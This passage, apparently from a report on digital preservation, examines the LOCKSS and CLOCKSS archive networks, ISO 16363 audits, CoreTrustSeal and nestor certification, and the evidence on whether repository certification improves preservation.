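The 2003 simulations assumed that libraries would run several independently written versions of the software, so that one flaw would expose only some of the machines. Rosenthal acknowledges that this never happened. The program's work was more complicated than the team expected, libraries had few developers to spare, and Stanford did nearly all the programming. A flaw or a malicious update could therefore give an attacker control of every machine at once, far more than the 34% that the simulated network withstood. The attacker could then change all the copies directly, without winning any polls.

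The LOCKSS program is rewriting its software as separate components. LOCKSS's *Release Notes* (2026) date the second beta of version 2.0 to 13 July 2026. The new version runs on more kinds of Linux and stores web content in WARC files. According to LOCKSS, the polling protocol remains the same, so old and new machines can vote together. In February 2025, LOCKSS (2025) advised CLOCKSS to wait for the second beta or later because the team was still improving performance for collections as large as CLOCKSS's.

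During a gradual changeover, a network would run both the old and new software for a while, and machines with the old software could catch errors that the new software made in copying files. The protection would be incomplete, because one team writes both versions and a machine stops voting on each archival unit while it moves that unit to the new system.

### When all the copies are wrong

Agreement among copies does not prove that they are correct. If a publisher's server sends every library an article with a missing table, all the copies will match. If one library had collected the complete version before the publisher changed it, a poll would mark that library's copy as damaged, and the protocol would try to replace it with the incomplete one.

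Agreement between copies is useful evidence of authenticity when libraries collected them separately. If the copies all came from one delivery, agreement shows only that the files have not changed since that delivery. A network can cover this gap by giving every host the depositor's original hashes and asking people to investigate when the hashes conflict with a poll. It would then have two ways to detect an error.

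Web pages create the opposite problem, in which good copies appear to differ. Publishers add download counts, advertisements and personal details to pages, and put watermarks in PDFs. The LOCKSS software has to filter these out before it compares the copies, and Rosenthal describes keeping the filters accurate as a continual task. A filter that removes too much could hide a real change to an article.

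### Networks of a dozen machines

Random sampling gives little protection in a small network. If each CLOCKSS poll used ten of the other eleven machines, there would be only eleven possible samples, so an attacker could easily predict the voters. The simulations of 1,000 machines are weak evidence of how well such a small network would resist attack.

CLOCKSS controls its membership instead. Its machines identify themselves with security certificates, and it leaves out the defences against fake identities. The certificates depend on secret keys, so CLOCKSS accepts some of the risk that the 2003 design tried to avoid. But a leaked key would do less damage than a leaked master signing key. A thief could impersonate one host but could not decide for the others which files are correct, and administrators could issue a new certificate.

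The requirement for a large majority still helps. With ten votes per poll and at most three dissenters allowed, an attacker would need to control at least seven of the 12 machines to make an honest one accept a false file. Six of the machines are in the United States. If a court there ordered their hosts to remove an article, the polls should raise alarms instead of spreading the deletion abroad. But the alarms would also stop automatic repairs to that article until people had settled the dispute. This protection depends on the hosts having separate administrators, because one person who controlled seven machines could defeat it.

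### The work left to each library

The designers wanted libraries to need only cheap equipment and little administration. In 2003, Maniatis and colleagues estimated that a computer costing less than $1,000 could hold about 210 years of the largest journal they had found. The machine needed no separate backups because other libraries held copies.

Much of the remaining work happens centrally. According to LOCKSS, the program has 13 staff who prepare publishers' content and update the software when publishers' websites change, and libraries' membership fees help pay for these staff. A network that stored files from a single depositor in a fixed format could avoid most of this work, though someone would still have to maintain the software.

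Each host also needs a person who can replace disks, install updates and respond to alarms. If a poll is inconclusive, staff may have to call several other libraries and compare their files. Moving to version 2.0 takes eight stages and normally requires a new machine. A host that cannot provide one should preferably have room on its existing machine for a second copy of its collection. LOCKSS does not appear to publish how many hours this work takes. Anyone recruiting hosts should therefore agree in advance who will do the work and who will cover when that person is away.

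## Auditing a repository against ISO 16363

People who deposit files with a repository usually can't see how many copies it keeps, who can delete them, or whether it has enough money for next year. An outside auditor can check these things for all of them. ISO 16363 is the international standard for such audits. Few repositories have ever been certified under it, but others use it to assess themselves. Portico and CLOCKSS were both audited using the checklist that preceded it.

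### How the standard came about

CCSDS, the space agencies' standards body, traces the idea of certifying digital repositories to 1996, when the Task Force on Archiving of Digital Information called for a certification process because organisations could not simply declare themselves trustworthy. In 2002 two library organisations, the Research Libraries Group and OCLC, published a report on the attributes of a trusted repository. They avoided detailed rules but recommended that someone write criteria an auditor could check.

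The Research Libraries Group and the US National Archives began developing criteria for auditing repositories in 2003. CCSDS extended and clarified their checklist, *Trustworthy Repositories Audit & Certification* (TRAC), and the result became ISO 16363 in 2012.

The second edition, ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems*, came out in March 2025. ISO charges for it, but CCSDS offers the same text free as CCSDS 652.0-M-2. Most of the changes are small, such as replacing "written" with "documented" and "metadata" with "information" in many requirements. The new edition clarifies how repositories should manage technical risks, expands the requirement to define a designated community, and adds a requirement on preservation planning. The most demanding change is probably that a repository must now set preservation objectives for each archival package or class of packages. These objectives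 are measurable things that users should be able to do with the material.

### What the standard requires

The standard calls its requirements metrics, although few of them involve measuring anything. They fall into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Mission, staff, policies, finances, contracts, plans for closure | The repository has enough staff for all its functions |
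| Digital objects | Accepting, packaging, preserving and giving access to material | The repository documents what finally happened to every submission |
| Infrastructure and security | Hardware, software, copies, security, disaster recovery | At least one copy of everything, and of the recovery plan, is off site |

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO), which has been through the audit process, counts 109 criteria in the 2012 edition of ISO 16363. Rosenthal, who prepared the CLOCKSS submission, counted 101 because he left out headings that only group other criteria.

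Each metric starts with one sentence on what the repository "shall" do. Notes then explain why this matters, give examples of suitable evidence, and often discuss how to interpret the requirement. The examples are illustrative, so a repository can offer other evidence if it satisfies the auditor.

Several metrics deal with common-cause failures, and they go further than NDSA's one-page grid. Metric 5.1.1.7 requires a plan for technical or operational failures that could damage several copies, such as a mistaken command that staff run on all of them. Under the notes to metric 5.1.2, no single person or event should be able to alter or delete files unless an approved policy allows it. Other notes list the risk of having the same staff look after several copies. Metric 5.1.1.7 does not cover a bankruptcy or court order that affects every copy, so an auditor would have to assess those risks under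 finances, contracts and succession.

### One metric, from its wording to the evidence

Metric 5.1.1.3 requires a repository to "have effective mechanisms to detect bit corruption or loss." The stated reason is that a repository needs to know that its packages are intact, or that any losses are within the limits its policy allows. Suitable evidence includes descriptions of the error-checking system, risk analyses, error reports and regular checks of the holdings. A sub-metric requires staff to report every incident to the repository's management and to repair or replace the damaged data.

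The notes recommend checksums or digital signatures. The only checksum they name is MD5, despite its known weakness against dishonest depositors.

The metric does not set a number of copies, an interval between checks or an acceptable rate of loss. The Internet Archive, which accepts that it will lose some data, could in principle meet the metric by stating a limit on loss and showing that it stays within that limit. This flexibility lets one standard cover very different collections, but it also means a depositor should read the repository's policy as well as its certificate.

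The evidence page that CLOCKSS published for this metric contains four links and one sentence, which states that the machines that collect journals and those that store them both use the LOCKSS polling protocol. In *TRAC Audit* (2014), a blog post about the process, Rosenthal explains that the team deliberately kept these pages short. Each one directed the auditors to longer documents, which the team also wanted to use in its own work.

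The auditors then asked to see the protocol working. The team ran its five-copy demonstration live on a laptop and showed them the detailed logs. The auditors also looked at status pages from the real CLOCKSS machines, which showed similar polls under way.

CLOCKSS later published instructions for repeating the demonstration, and the LOCKSS team included the demonstration in a release of the software. In the sample log, the test that damages and repairs a file takes less than a minute. Few repositories offer evidence that outsiders can reproduce on their own computers. But the demonstration shows only that the software can repair a file. It doesn't show that the journals in the archive were intact.

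### From self-assessment to surveillance visits

To conform, a repository must document its design and satisfy an auditor on every metric. CCSDS accepts that the requirements can't cover every detail, so the result depends partly on the auditor's judgement. The certifier must decide whether to issue a certificate, but the audit should also identify areas for improvement.

The best public record of a full audit comes from GPO, whose GovInfo repository holds US government publications. GPO's *Trusted Digital Repository Audit and Certification* (2021) gives the dates:

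1. **Self-assessment, 2015–2016.** A trainee archivist on a one-year placement gathered documents and assessed the repository against each criterion. Staff then reviewed and expanded GPO's policies and procedures.
2. **Finding an auditor, August 2016 to early 2018.** GPO asked which organisations could do the work, invited bids and awarded a contract.
3. **Stage 1, June to September 2018.** The auditors made an initial assessment, and GPO responded to their questions and concerns.
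4. **Stage 2, December 2018.** The auditors spent two days on site, where they interviewed staff, watched demonstrations and inspected the storage hardware.
5. **Decision, 28 December 2018.** The certifier's committee found no remaining failures to conform and awarded the certificate.
6. **Surveillance.** The auditors return every year for a smaller audit, and every three years for a full one.

A companion standard, ISO 16919, covers the bodies that certify repositories. CCSDS publishes its text for free as *Requirements for Bodies Providing Audit and Certification of Candidate Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2024). It adds a few rules to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. An audit team must have at least two auditors. The certifier's staff must be able to judge budgets, contracts and succession plans as well as storage technology. They may point out opportunities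 for improvement but not recommend particular solutions, and they must be independent of whoever carried out the self-assessment.

Stage 2 must take place on site unless extraordinary events prevent it. ISO (2025) lists clarified rules on remote audits among the main changes in the new edition. GPO's auditors had already worked by video during the pandemic.

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the repository has confidential information that it can't show the auditors. If the auditors can't do their work without it, the audit can't go ahead until the repository gives them access. The certifier decides how much it needs to see, so it has a lot of discretion when most of the holdings are secret.

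A national accreditation body checks that a certifier follows these rules. Research Data Alliance's *ISO certification of trusted repositories* reports that India's accreditation board approved the first certifier, the Primary Trustworthy Digital Repository Authorisation Body (PTAB), a company in Dorset, England. Around 2022, GPO knew of no other accredited certifier, and none appears to have emerged since.

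PTAB's team members wrote ISO 16363, and many of them also wrote OAIS. They presumably know the standard better than anyone, but the same small group has written the rules, trained auditors and issued the certificates. If PTAB closed, repositories might have nobody to renew their certification.

### Who has held a certificate

PTAB's *Certified clients*, in a copy from December 2020, lists two organisations. The later events for GovInfo come from GPO.

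| Repository | Certified | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Indira Gandhi National Centre for the Arts, New Delhi | 27 November 2017 | PTAB withdrew the certificate on 27 July 2020 and required a new certification |
| GovInfo, US Government Publishing Office | 28 December 2018 | GPO passed yearly surveillance audits, a new full audit in December 2022 and another surveillance audit in December 2023 |

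The current number of certified repositories is less clear. GPO stated that in February 2024 it was the only certified organisation in the world. In a later, undated press release about joining the Digital Preservation Coalition, GPO describes GovInfo as one of two certified repositories but does not name the other. GPO may have counted the Indian centre, or PTAB may have certified another repository.

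GPO's *Digital Preservation* page on the GovInfo website still displayed the certification mark in August 2026. On a three-year cycle, GPO's next full audit would have been due at the end of 2025, but GPO does not appear to have published a result.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, has shown interest in certification but does not appear to have obtained a certificate. It joined GPO and the Indian centre on a conference panel of repositories that had a certificate or were working towards one (Giaretta, LaPlant and colleagues, 2019), but it was not on PTAB's list the following year.

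### The earlier audits of Portico and CLOCKSS

Before PTAB issued its first certificate, the Center for Research Libraries (CRL), a library consortium, was auditing repositories that its members relied on. It based its certification on TRAC and also consulted ISO 16363. When CRL audited CLOCKSS, ISO had not approved a way to accredit certifiers.

CRL scores each repository from 1 to 5 in three areas. A score of 1 is enough for certification and allows minor defects, even widespread ones, but no major flaws. CRL published its report on Portico in 2010 and its first report on CLOCKSS in 2014, then revisited the CLOCKSS audit in 2018. The scores for CLOCKSS come from CRL's 2018 report and a CLOCKSS announcement comparing the two audits.

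| Area | CLOCKSS, 2014 | CLOCKSS, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 4 | 5 |
| Digital objects | 4 | 4 |
| Technology and security | 5 | 5 |
| Total out of 15 | 13 | 14 |

Rosenthal announced in *TRAC Certification of CLOCKSS Archive* (2014) that CLOCKSS's total equalled the previous best, and that no repository had earned a perfect score for technology before. Portico's total in 2010 was therefore at most 13, with no more than 4 for technology. A one-point difference between archives means little, because CRL assigns the scores by judgement and each score covers dozens of criteria.

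CRL's main finding in 2014 was that CLOCKSS had no formal succession plan. CLOCKSS signed one in October 2018, so it was certified for four years without a formal arrangement for its own closure. Reading the report behind a certificate can reveal gaps like this.

CRL also examined how CLOCKSS would keep articles understandable. CLOCKSS assumes that publishers put readable articles online, readers notice any faults, and publishers correct them. CRL pointed out that this doesn't apply to files that publishers send directly to the archive, because those files may be unreadable even if the website works. CRL still accepted the approach as reasonable for a dark archive, on much the same economic grounds as Rosenthal's case against early conversion.

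CRL was more worried about the collapse of a large publisher, which could suddenly raise the cost of releasing journals. It advised CLOCKSS to work out detailed scenarios. It also thought a six-month wait before release was likely too long in fields such as medicine.

The auditors of CLOCKSS found one real failure. Before their visit they sent 36 questions, two of which were about content that looked incomplete. One was a misunderstanding, but in the other case CLOCKSS had released a journal without all its content because staff had not followed the release procedure. CLOCKSS normally crawled this publisher's website, but this time the publisher had sent files directly, which confused the staff. The staff later corrected the release.

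While writing down its procedures for the audit, the team also found that some members understood a process differently or were not following the documented version. It began assigning duties to roles instead of named people and set up a formal system for approving changes to the documents. These improvements would have been useful even if CRL had refused the certificate.

### What an audit costs

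ISO 16363 audits have no standard price. According to GPO, the certifier and the repository agree on a price for each audit. Accounts from audited repositories suggest that staff time is a large part of the cost.

CLOCKSS began preparing about six months before it signed its contract with CRL in July 2013, and received certification a year after signing. Rosenthal worked on the submission full-time from June to September. In a companion post, also called *TRAC Audit* (2014), he estimates that the whole audit took two to three person-years of senior staff time. Junior staff could do little of the work because they didn't know the whole system well enough.

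Chronopolis, a preservation network managed from the University of California San Diego, reported needing the equivalent of three full-time staff for its TRAC audit, which ran from the summer of 2010 to the winter of 2012. Chronopolis produced hundreds of pages of documents, partly because it had to collect information from several independent partners. GPO took four years from announcing its plan to receiving its certificate, although the external audit took only the last seven months.

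Rosenthal thought that CLOCKSS got considerable value from its audit, but that it was "debatable" whether this value justified the resources and disruption. He argued that future readers will lose access mainly because repositories can't afford to preserve enough material, so spending on certification could leave more of it unprotected. As an engineer on the audited system, he had reason to resent the interruption, but the excellent result CLOCKSS had just received gave him little motive to attack the process.

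GPO takes a more favourable view, reporting that certification strengthened trust in its repository. It also values having had outsiders carry out the audit. These benefits may be greater for a large agency with a legal duty to publish government documents than for a small archive whose few depositors already know its staff.

Later audits should be cheaper because a repository can update its existing documents. Repositories can also learn from each other's submissions. The CLOCKSS team modelled its submission on one made public by Scholars Portal, a Canadian repository, and then published most of its own. Rosenthal wanted repositories to publish their documents by default and withhold one only if they could justify it. The ISO process does not require this, although GPO has released PTAB's 2018 report.

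### Why so few repositories have followed

GPO found that many institutions felt unprepared for a full audit. They were unsure of the cost, doubted that senior managers would support it, had trouble defining a designated community, or did not know which parts of a complicated system the audit should cover. Few repositories hold the certificate, so it attracts few new applicants and gives certifiers little business. GPO has also obtained CoreTrustSeal, a lighter certification based on peer review, partly in case accredited ISO auditors become unavailable.

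ISO 16363 has more influence than the number of certificates suggests. The British Library has assessed itself against repository standards, and the US National Archives planned its fourth two-yearly self-assessment for 2025, according to May's *16363 Reasons to Trust*. A self-assessment can reveal missing procedures at much lower cost than an external audit. But outsiders must rely on the repository's own account of the result, and staff may miss the same weaknesses they miss in their daily work.

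Rosenthal also objects that the standard depends too heavily on OAIS. CLOCKSS had difficulty describing its work in OAIS terms for several reasons:

- It didn't know who would eventually read its dark archive, so it struggled to define a designated community.
- Its crawlers collect a continuous stream of articles, whereas OAIS describes a producer handing over finished packages.
- Its copies are spread across many institutions, and Stanford runs its operations under contract. In his view OAIS does not deal properly with either arrangement.

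Rosenthal called for a revision that relied less on OAIS, but many of the changes in the 2025 edition bring it closer to the new version of OAIS. CRL certified CLOCKSS with high scores despite the mismatch between its practices and OAIS, so auditors can evidently work around it. But the staff had to spend time translating their practices into terms that did not fit. A week before the visit, the auditors' draft of how CLOCKSS matched the OAIS packages contained significant misunderstandings, which Rosenthal had to correct.

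### Testing the paperwork or the holdings

Much of the evidence listed in ISO 16363 consists of policies, plans, job descriptions and logs, so a repository could have excellent documents even if its files were damaged. CRL acknowledges that it could not independently and comprehensively verify that the content of CLOCKSS was present and intact. When the auditors asked for sample content, CLOCKSS had to refuse because its contracts did not allow access before a trigger event. It gave them lists of the files in two archival units instead.

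The main argument for auditing paperwork is that many causes of loss leave no trace in the files until it is too late. Checksums can't reveal an expiring grant, a contract that lets a depositor demand deletion, or a missing succession plan. The standard also mentions practical tests, including random retrieval of files, trial restorations from backups and disaster drills, but only as examples of evidence, so a depositor should ask which of them the auditors saw.

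CRL said the journals CLOCKSS had released showed that it was storing content successfully. By September 2018, CLOCKSS had opened 53 of the roughly 15,000 titles in its archive, or about 0.4%. Which journals it opened depended on publishers' decisions to close or drop them. One release was incomplete, and outsiders could see this because the journal was open. CRL made continued certification conditional on regular disclosures and inspections of the archive's catalogue data. These inspections can show that a volume is missing from the catalogue, but not that an article is damaged.

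Auditors could test a dark archive more directly without reading its contents. They could choose 300 files at random from those that publishers had sent to the archive and still had copies of. For each file, the archive and the publisher would both answer the kind of random-number challenge that Altman and Landau proposed, and the auditors would compare the answers. If 1% of the archive's files were damaged or missing, the chance of all 300 answers matching would be about 5%.

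This test would catch widespread damage but would probably miss a handful of bad files. To rule out damage to as few as one file in a thousand, the auditors would need to test about 3,000 files. That would still take only modest computing compared with the two or three person-years spent preparing documents. The test would work poorly for crawled web pages, which often differ slightly from the publisher's current version.

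## CoreTrustSeal and what certification shows

A repository that can't spare years of staff time for an ISO audit can apply for CoreTrustSeal, the most widely used certificate of its kind. The repository assesses itself against 16 requirements, and two people from certified repositories review its answers without visiting the site. The review costs €3,000, the certificate lasts three years, and CoreTrustSeal publishes every successful application.

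CoreTrustSeal grew out of two older schemes. The Data Seal of Approval mainly served archives in the humanities and social sciences. The World Data System, part of the International Science Council, mainly certified data centres in the earth and space sciences. *The Perceived Value of Acquiring Data Seals of Approval* (Donaldson, Dillo and colleagues, 2017) explains that the two organisations wanted to simplify the choice of certification for repositories and encourage more of them to apply. The organisations agreed on common requirements and launched CoreTrustSeal in September 2017. A non-profit foundation registered in the Netherlands now runs it.

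### The requirements for 2026–2028

CoreTrustSeal (2025) published the current requirements in November 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. They cover largely the same topics as ISO 16363 but in far less detail.

| Group | Requirement | What the repository has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | R01 Mission and scope | An explicit mission to preserve material actively and give access to it |
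| | R02 Rights management | The rights it needs, and checks that users respect the terms |
| | R03 Continuity of service | A plan for continued access and preservation |
| | R04 Legal and ethical | Compliance with laws and ethical norms, as far as possible |
| | R05 Governance and resources | Enough money and staff, under clear governance |
| | R06 Expertise and guidance | Continuing access to expert advice, in-house or external |
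| Digital objects | R07 Provenance and authenticity | A record of where material came from and what has changed |
| | R08 Deposit and appraisal | Defined criteria for accepting material |
| | R09 Preservation plan | Documented responsibility for long-term preservation |
| | R10 Quality assurance | Technical checks, and enough information for users to judge quality |
| | R11 Workflows | Defined procedures from deposit to access |
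| | R12 Discovery and identification | A way to search, and permanent identifiers for citation |
| | R13 Reuse | The information users need to understand the material over time |
| Technology | R14 Storage and integrity | Documented ways to detect and repair unwanted changes |
| | R15 Technical infrastructure | Well-supported hardware and software |
| | R16 Security | Protection for buildings, systems, data and users |

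CoreTrustSeal makes all 16 requirements mandatory and gives them equal weight, so a repository can't make up for poor storage with an excellent catalogue. Applicants also describe their designated community and the level of care they give to deposits.

Those levels are the biggest change from the 2023–2025 version, according to a board member quoted in DANS's *CoreTrustSeal requirements updated following community feedback* (2025). DANS is the Dutch national centre for research data. For the table of river heights, the four levels might work like this:

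- **Level zero:** the repository stores the CSV file and distributes it exactly as it arrived.
- **Deposit compliance:** the repository checks the file against set criteria and may reject it if, for example, nobody has recorded the unit.
- **Initial curation:** staff find out the unit and add it to the documentation themselves.
- **Active preservation:** the repository also takes long-term responsibility for keeping the file usable. If hydrologists in 2050 no longer recognise the zero level of the 1998 gauge, staff have to explain it.

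The other changes are small. Dolinar, of the Slovenian social science data archive, compared the two versions in slides for a workshop held shortly before the final text came out. R01 now requires a mission to "actively preserve" material, where it previously required only "preserve". In R08, "accessibility" replaces "understandability", although R13 still covers understanding. The other 14 requirements kept their wording. Applications already under review stayed on the old version, so a certificate awarded in 2026 may be based on either version.

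### From self-assessment to certificate

CoreTrustSeal's *Application and certification process* and its guide for reviewers describe the following steps:

1. The repository opens an application in an online tool and has three months to complete its self-assessment. Under each requirement it describes its practice, links to evidence and rates its own compliance, for example as "in progress" or "implemented". It can attach confidential documents.
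2. It pays the fee, which covers the review but does not guarantee a certificate.
3. The reviewers may first check whether the repository is in scope. If it seems not to be, the CoreTrustSeal board returns the application with an explanation. The repository has up to five attempts to pass this check.
4. In the full review, the reviewers accept each answer or ask for a revision, and they can propose a lower rating. The board assesses their comments and responds to the applicant.
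5. The repository revises its answers. One fee covers up to five versions.
6. If the board approves, CoreTrustSeal publishes the application with a permanent identifier and deletes the attachments.
7. The repository receives a reminder six months before the certificate expires. It stays on the public list for six months after expiry, so a depositor should check the date as well as the name.

The scope check excludes services that only store files. CoreTrustSeal's *Best Practice for Reviewers*, last updated in January 2026, lists three questions: whether the applicant has clearly defined its designated community, whether it actively preserves its holdings, and whether the information it supplies with them meets that community's needs. DANS's *Signpost Certification*, a practical guide for applicants, says that keeping the bits intact is not enough. A university server that stored datasets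 and checked their hashes for decades would therefore be out of scope, and the same rule would apply to a vault for model weights.

A repository can pay another organisation to store its files or convert their formats, but it must make the decisions about preservation itself. This rule is harder to apply when several repositories share a platform, and in 2026 the CoreTrustSeal board opened a consultation on shared infrastructure and responsibility.

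DANS advises CoreTrustSeal applicants to allow one to four hours a week for a year, or roughly 50 to 200 hours, whereas CLOCKSS spent two to three person-years on its audit. The DANS estimate assumes that the repository already does most of what it describes in its application. Writing a missing policy or buying better storage would take longer.

DANS reports that a successful application takes four to five rounds on average. If everyone used the full time allowed, these rounds would take 19 to 24 months from the first submission, close to CoreTrustSeal's two-year limit. The 2026 guide asks reviewers to finish in one month instead of two, which would cut the range to about 15 to 20 months. RDA France (2025) listed the lengthy review among the main points from an international session on certification. Reviewers are volunteers, and CoreTrustSeal now takes a third off the renewal fee for repositories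 whose staff complete at least six reviews. It can also waive the fee, for example for repositories in poorer countries.

### What reviewers accept

CoreTrustSeal publishes successful applications but not failed ones, so the public record contains few very bad answers. Dolinar's slides fill this gap with sample answers for training, without naming the repositories.

| Requirement | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
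|---|---|---|
| R01 Mission | The repository "obviously has a mission to preserve data", although no document states it | A public policy, approved by the governing board, commits the repository to preservation |
| R06 Expertise | "All staff is knowledgeable" | An external board oversees the work and gives advice |
| R09 Preservation plan | Checking the bits of published datasets is all the preservation they need | The repository keeps the original, makes a copy in an open format and publishes its list of preferred formats |
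| R10 Quality | The depositor alone is responsible | A curator checks each dataset with software and expert judgement |
| R14 Storage | "The repository uses checksums for all data" | Staff create a checksum for every file when a deposit moves into archival storage |

The stronger answers identify who does the work, when they do it or which document requires it, so a reviewer can ask for proof. But even the better answer on storage relies on MD5, an ageing checksum algorithm, and doesn't cover how often anyone recomputes the checksums, who could delete every copy, or whether staff have ever restored a file from a backup. CoreTrustSeal asks applicants for documented procedures at each storage location, so a careful reviewer would ask for more detail, though reviewers vary in how hard they press.

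A repository can also earn the certificate while some of its work is unfinished. The reviewers' guide says only that applicants for renewal should explain why a requirement is still "in progress" after three years. The rating matters most for R03, on continuity, where a repository can't claim more than "in progress" without a formal written agreement with a successor. CoreTrustSeal (2026) acknowledges that many repositories, especially small or new ones, find this requirement among the hardest. *CoreTrustSeal requirements 2023*, by an Australian group of applicants, also classes it as hard. A depositor who sees only the seal on a website won't know whether anyone has agreed to take over the files.

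### How many repositories are certified

Dolinar's figures from November 2025, the latest available, show that CoreTrustSeal had certified 263 repositories, 133 of which held a valid certificate. About 50 repositories a year were earning or renewing one. In April 2023, Frank, in *Repository Staff Attitudes about the Value of Trustworthy Digital Repository Certification*, counted about 85 current certificates and 38 expired ones. The number of valid certificates therefore grew by more than half in two and a half years.

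The total of 263 probably includes repositories that held only one of the two older seals. Even if all 50 certificates a year had gone to new applicants, CoreTrustSeal could hardly have grown from the 123 that Frank counted to 263.

About half of the 263 no longer have a valid certificate. Some may still be going through a slow renewal, while others may have merged, closed or decided that the certificate wasn't worth renewing. CoreTrustSeal does not appear to publish the reasons, which would be useful evidence of the certificate's value to those who have held it. Coverage is also uneven across regions. RDA France counted 18 active and 13 expired certificates in the Asia-Pacific region, and five in Africa.

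Funders' rules explain part of the demand for certification. CLARIN, a European network of language data repositories, requires its technical centres to hold the certificate (Research Latvia, *CLARIN-LV successfully reacquires trusted repository status*, 2026). Thousands of other repositories have no certificate, and most have no funder asking for one.

### The nestor Seal

The nestor Seal is a tier of certification between CoreTrustSeal and ISO 16363. It comes from nestor, a German network for digital preservation, and uses the 34 criteria of the German standard DIN 31644. A European framework calls the three tiers core, extended and formal certification. Donaldson (2020) explains in *Certification information on trustworthy digital repository websites* that to reach the extended level, a repository first obtains core certification, then publishes a more detailed self-assessment that outsiders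 have reviewed.

| | CoreTrustSeal | nestor Seal | ISO 16363 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 16 | 34 | More than 100 |
| Examination | Two peers review a self-assessment | Outside reviewers examine a more detailed self-assessment | At least two auditors examine documents and visit the site |
| Public self-assessment | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Repositories certified, late 2025 | 133 with a valid certificate | 5 | 1 or 2 |

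Few repositories have adopted the nestor Seal. Four held it in April 2020, two of which also had CoreTrustSeal, and Dolinar counted five in 2025. It would suit a repository that wants a more thorough review than CoreTrustSeal offers but can't afford a full audit, though few depositors outside Germany are likely to recognise it.

### What certified repositories gained

Most research on certification consists of interviews with people whose repositories passed. They know the process but have reasons to speak well of it, since they paid for the certificate and used it to attract depositors.

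Donaldson and colleagues interviewed 15 representatives of repositories with the Data Seal of Approval in 2015 and 2016. They had invited every holder of the seal, and 23% agreed. Six of the 15 interviewees had served on the seal's board. Of 432 statements about benefits, 20% were about the confidence of funders, depositors and users, 16% about better documentation, and 15% about reassurance that the repository was following good practice. Only 6% were about standing out from other repositories. These shares measure how often people raised a subject, including when they were critical, so they don't reliably show the size of each benefit.

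The most concrete benefit of the seal was financial. CLARIN required the seal and gave its members financial support, and other repositories mentioned their seals in grant applications. Several interviewees thought that depositors liked the seal. Interviewees disagreed about whether people who download data value it, and one thought that some of these users did not know or care about it.

*Repository Staff Perspectives on the Benefits of Trustworthy Digital Repository Certification* (Frank, 2023) gives a harsher picture. It draws on 2016 interviews with 21 staff at all six repositories certified under TRAC (the checklist behind ISO 16363), including Portico and CLOCKSS. Twelve interviewees described benefits to the repository's own work, and nine described benefits in its dealings with outsiders. All 21 called certification very expensive, and six argued that it wasn't worth the cost or had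 other serious drawbacks.

Many of the benefits inside the repositories came from writing things down. One team assumed it already had the policies the auditors wanted, then found that "in a lot of cases we actually didn't have them". The person who described this thought an outside audit was much better than a self-assessment, in which "you can cheat a lot, inadvertently".

None of the 21 said their files were safer or better preserved after the audit. Frank's interviews were not designed to measure this, and better documentation could prevent a loss years later. Still, the interviewees were asked to describe the value of certification, so they had good reason to mention safer files if they had noticed an improvement.

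The TRAC interviews can't show whether CoreTrustSeal is worth its much lower price. In 2021, Frank surveyed 171 repositories with CoreTrustSeal or one of the older seals, and about 54% responded. Preliminary results from 86 written answers had much the same common themes as the interviews: showing outsiders that the repository is trustworthy, accountability, better processes, and standing out from uncertified repositories.

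The published self-assessments give some idea of how repositories change. Digital Scholarship, an online bibliography, summarises a study of 175 audit reports written between 2010 and 2020 for CoreTrustSeal and the Data Seal of Approval. Many repositories kept their compliance ratings high or raised them at each renewal. But only 36 of the 127 repositories in the sample had renewed, and most ratings were already near the maximum, which left little room to detect progress. Higher ratings may reflect real improvements, such as new storage or quality checks, or greater skill at writing applications. The study also doesn't show what happened at repositories that gave up and never renewed.

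Repository staff have strong reasons to work through the requirements, and much of the benefit is free. CoreTrustSeal publishes its requirements and guidance, so staff can use them without applying. One participant in a support programme run by FAIRsFAIR, a European project on research data, recommended that repositories apply even if they might fail, because the process would improve them anyway. A small repository could get some of the benefit of outside review without the fee by asking a colleague elsewhere to challenge its answers.

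### What the certificate tells an outsider

Depositors, however, want to know whether their files will still exist and make sense in thirty years, and the certificate is much weaker evidence of that. One of Frank's interviewees complained that TRAC auditors "certify that you do what you say you do", without judging whether those practices are good. Another pointed out that two repositories could get the same score for very different levels of preservation. This weakness is greater in CoreTrustSeal because its reviewers work from documents and don't inspect the disks or interview the staff.

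Peer review also has limits. Reviewers know the work and can spot an evasive answer, but they come from the same profession as the applicants. Frank (2022), in *Risk in the CoreTrustSeal data repository certification process*, found that staff held similar views about the sources of risk whether or not they had served as reviewers. Applicants and reviewers could therefore both miss a threat that the whole profession underestimates. The field has misjudged threats before, if Rosenthal is right that it was long preoccupied with obsolete formats.

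Frank reports that the people who wrote and applied the TRAC criteria disagreed with repository staff about whether certified repositories deserve long-term trust. Across 42 interviews, staff were more doubtful that good documents meant good preservation. Several, for example, thought a written succession plan gave little assurance that the files would outlive the repository. *Designated Community* (2022), based on interviews with people involved in TRAC audits, describes their uncertainty about how to apply the central idea of a designated community.

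Repositories also do little to help outsiders interpret the seal. Donaldson examined the websites of 91 certified repositories in 2020. Nearly three-quarters displayed a seal and stated that they were certified, and nearly 60% posted an audit report, but little more than a third explained how certification works.

No published study appears to compare data loss or closure between certified and uncertified repositories. Donaldson wrote in 2020 that nobody knew whether certified repositories preserve information better than they did before certification, or better than uncertified ones, and that still seems to be true. Certified repositories can close, as the NASA-funded data centre SEDAC did.

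It would be difficult to compare certified and uncertified repositories fairly, because those with steady funding and capable staff are more likely to apply for certification and would probably survive longer even if it did nothing. Researchers would have to match each certified repository with an uncertified one of similar age, size and income. Data loss would be even harder to compare, because institutions tend to hide it and certified repositories may be better at detecting it.

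The number of certified repositories is also small. If 2% of comparable repositories closed each year and certification made no difference, about 13 of 133 certified repositories would close within five years. If certification halved the risk, about seven would close. But even if certification had no effect, seven or fewer would close by chance about one time in twenty. A smaller benefit would be very hard to detect without following the repositories for much longer.

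The absence of a certificate is also weak evidence of how well a repository preserves its holdings. The Internet Archive does not appear to have one, yet it has kept web pages for thirty years. Many small repositories have never applied because nobody required them to.

The published application is more useful to a depositor than the seal. It sets out the repository's claims about funding, copies and succession in a form the depositor can check, and the ratings show which work is unfinished. CoreTrustSeal deletes the attachments, so the depositor may have to ask the repository for the documents behind the most important answers. A repository that was reviewed recently should be able to find them quickly.

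## Planning for the repository's own closure

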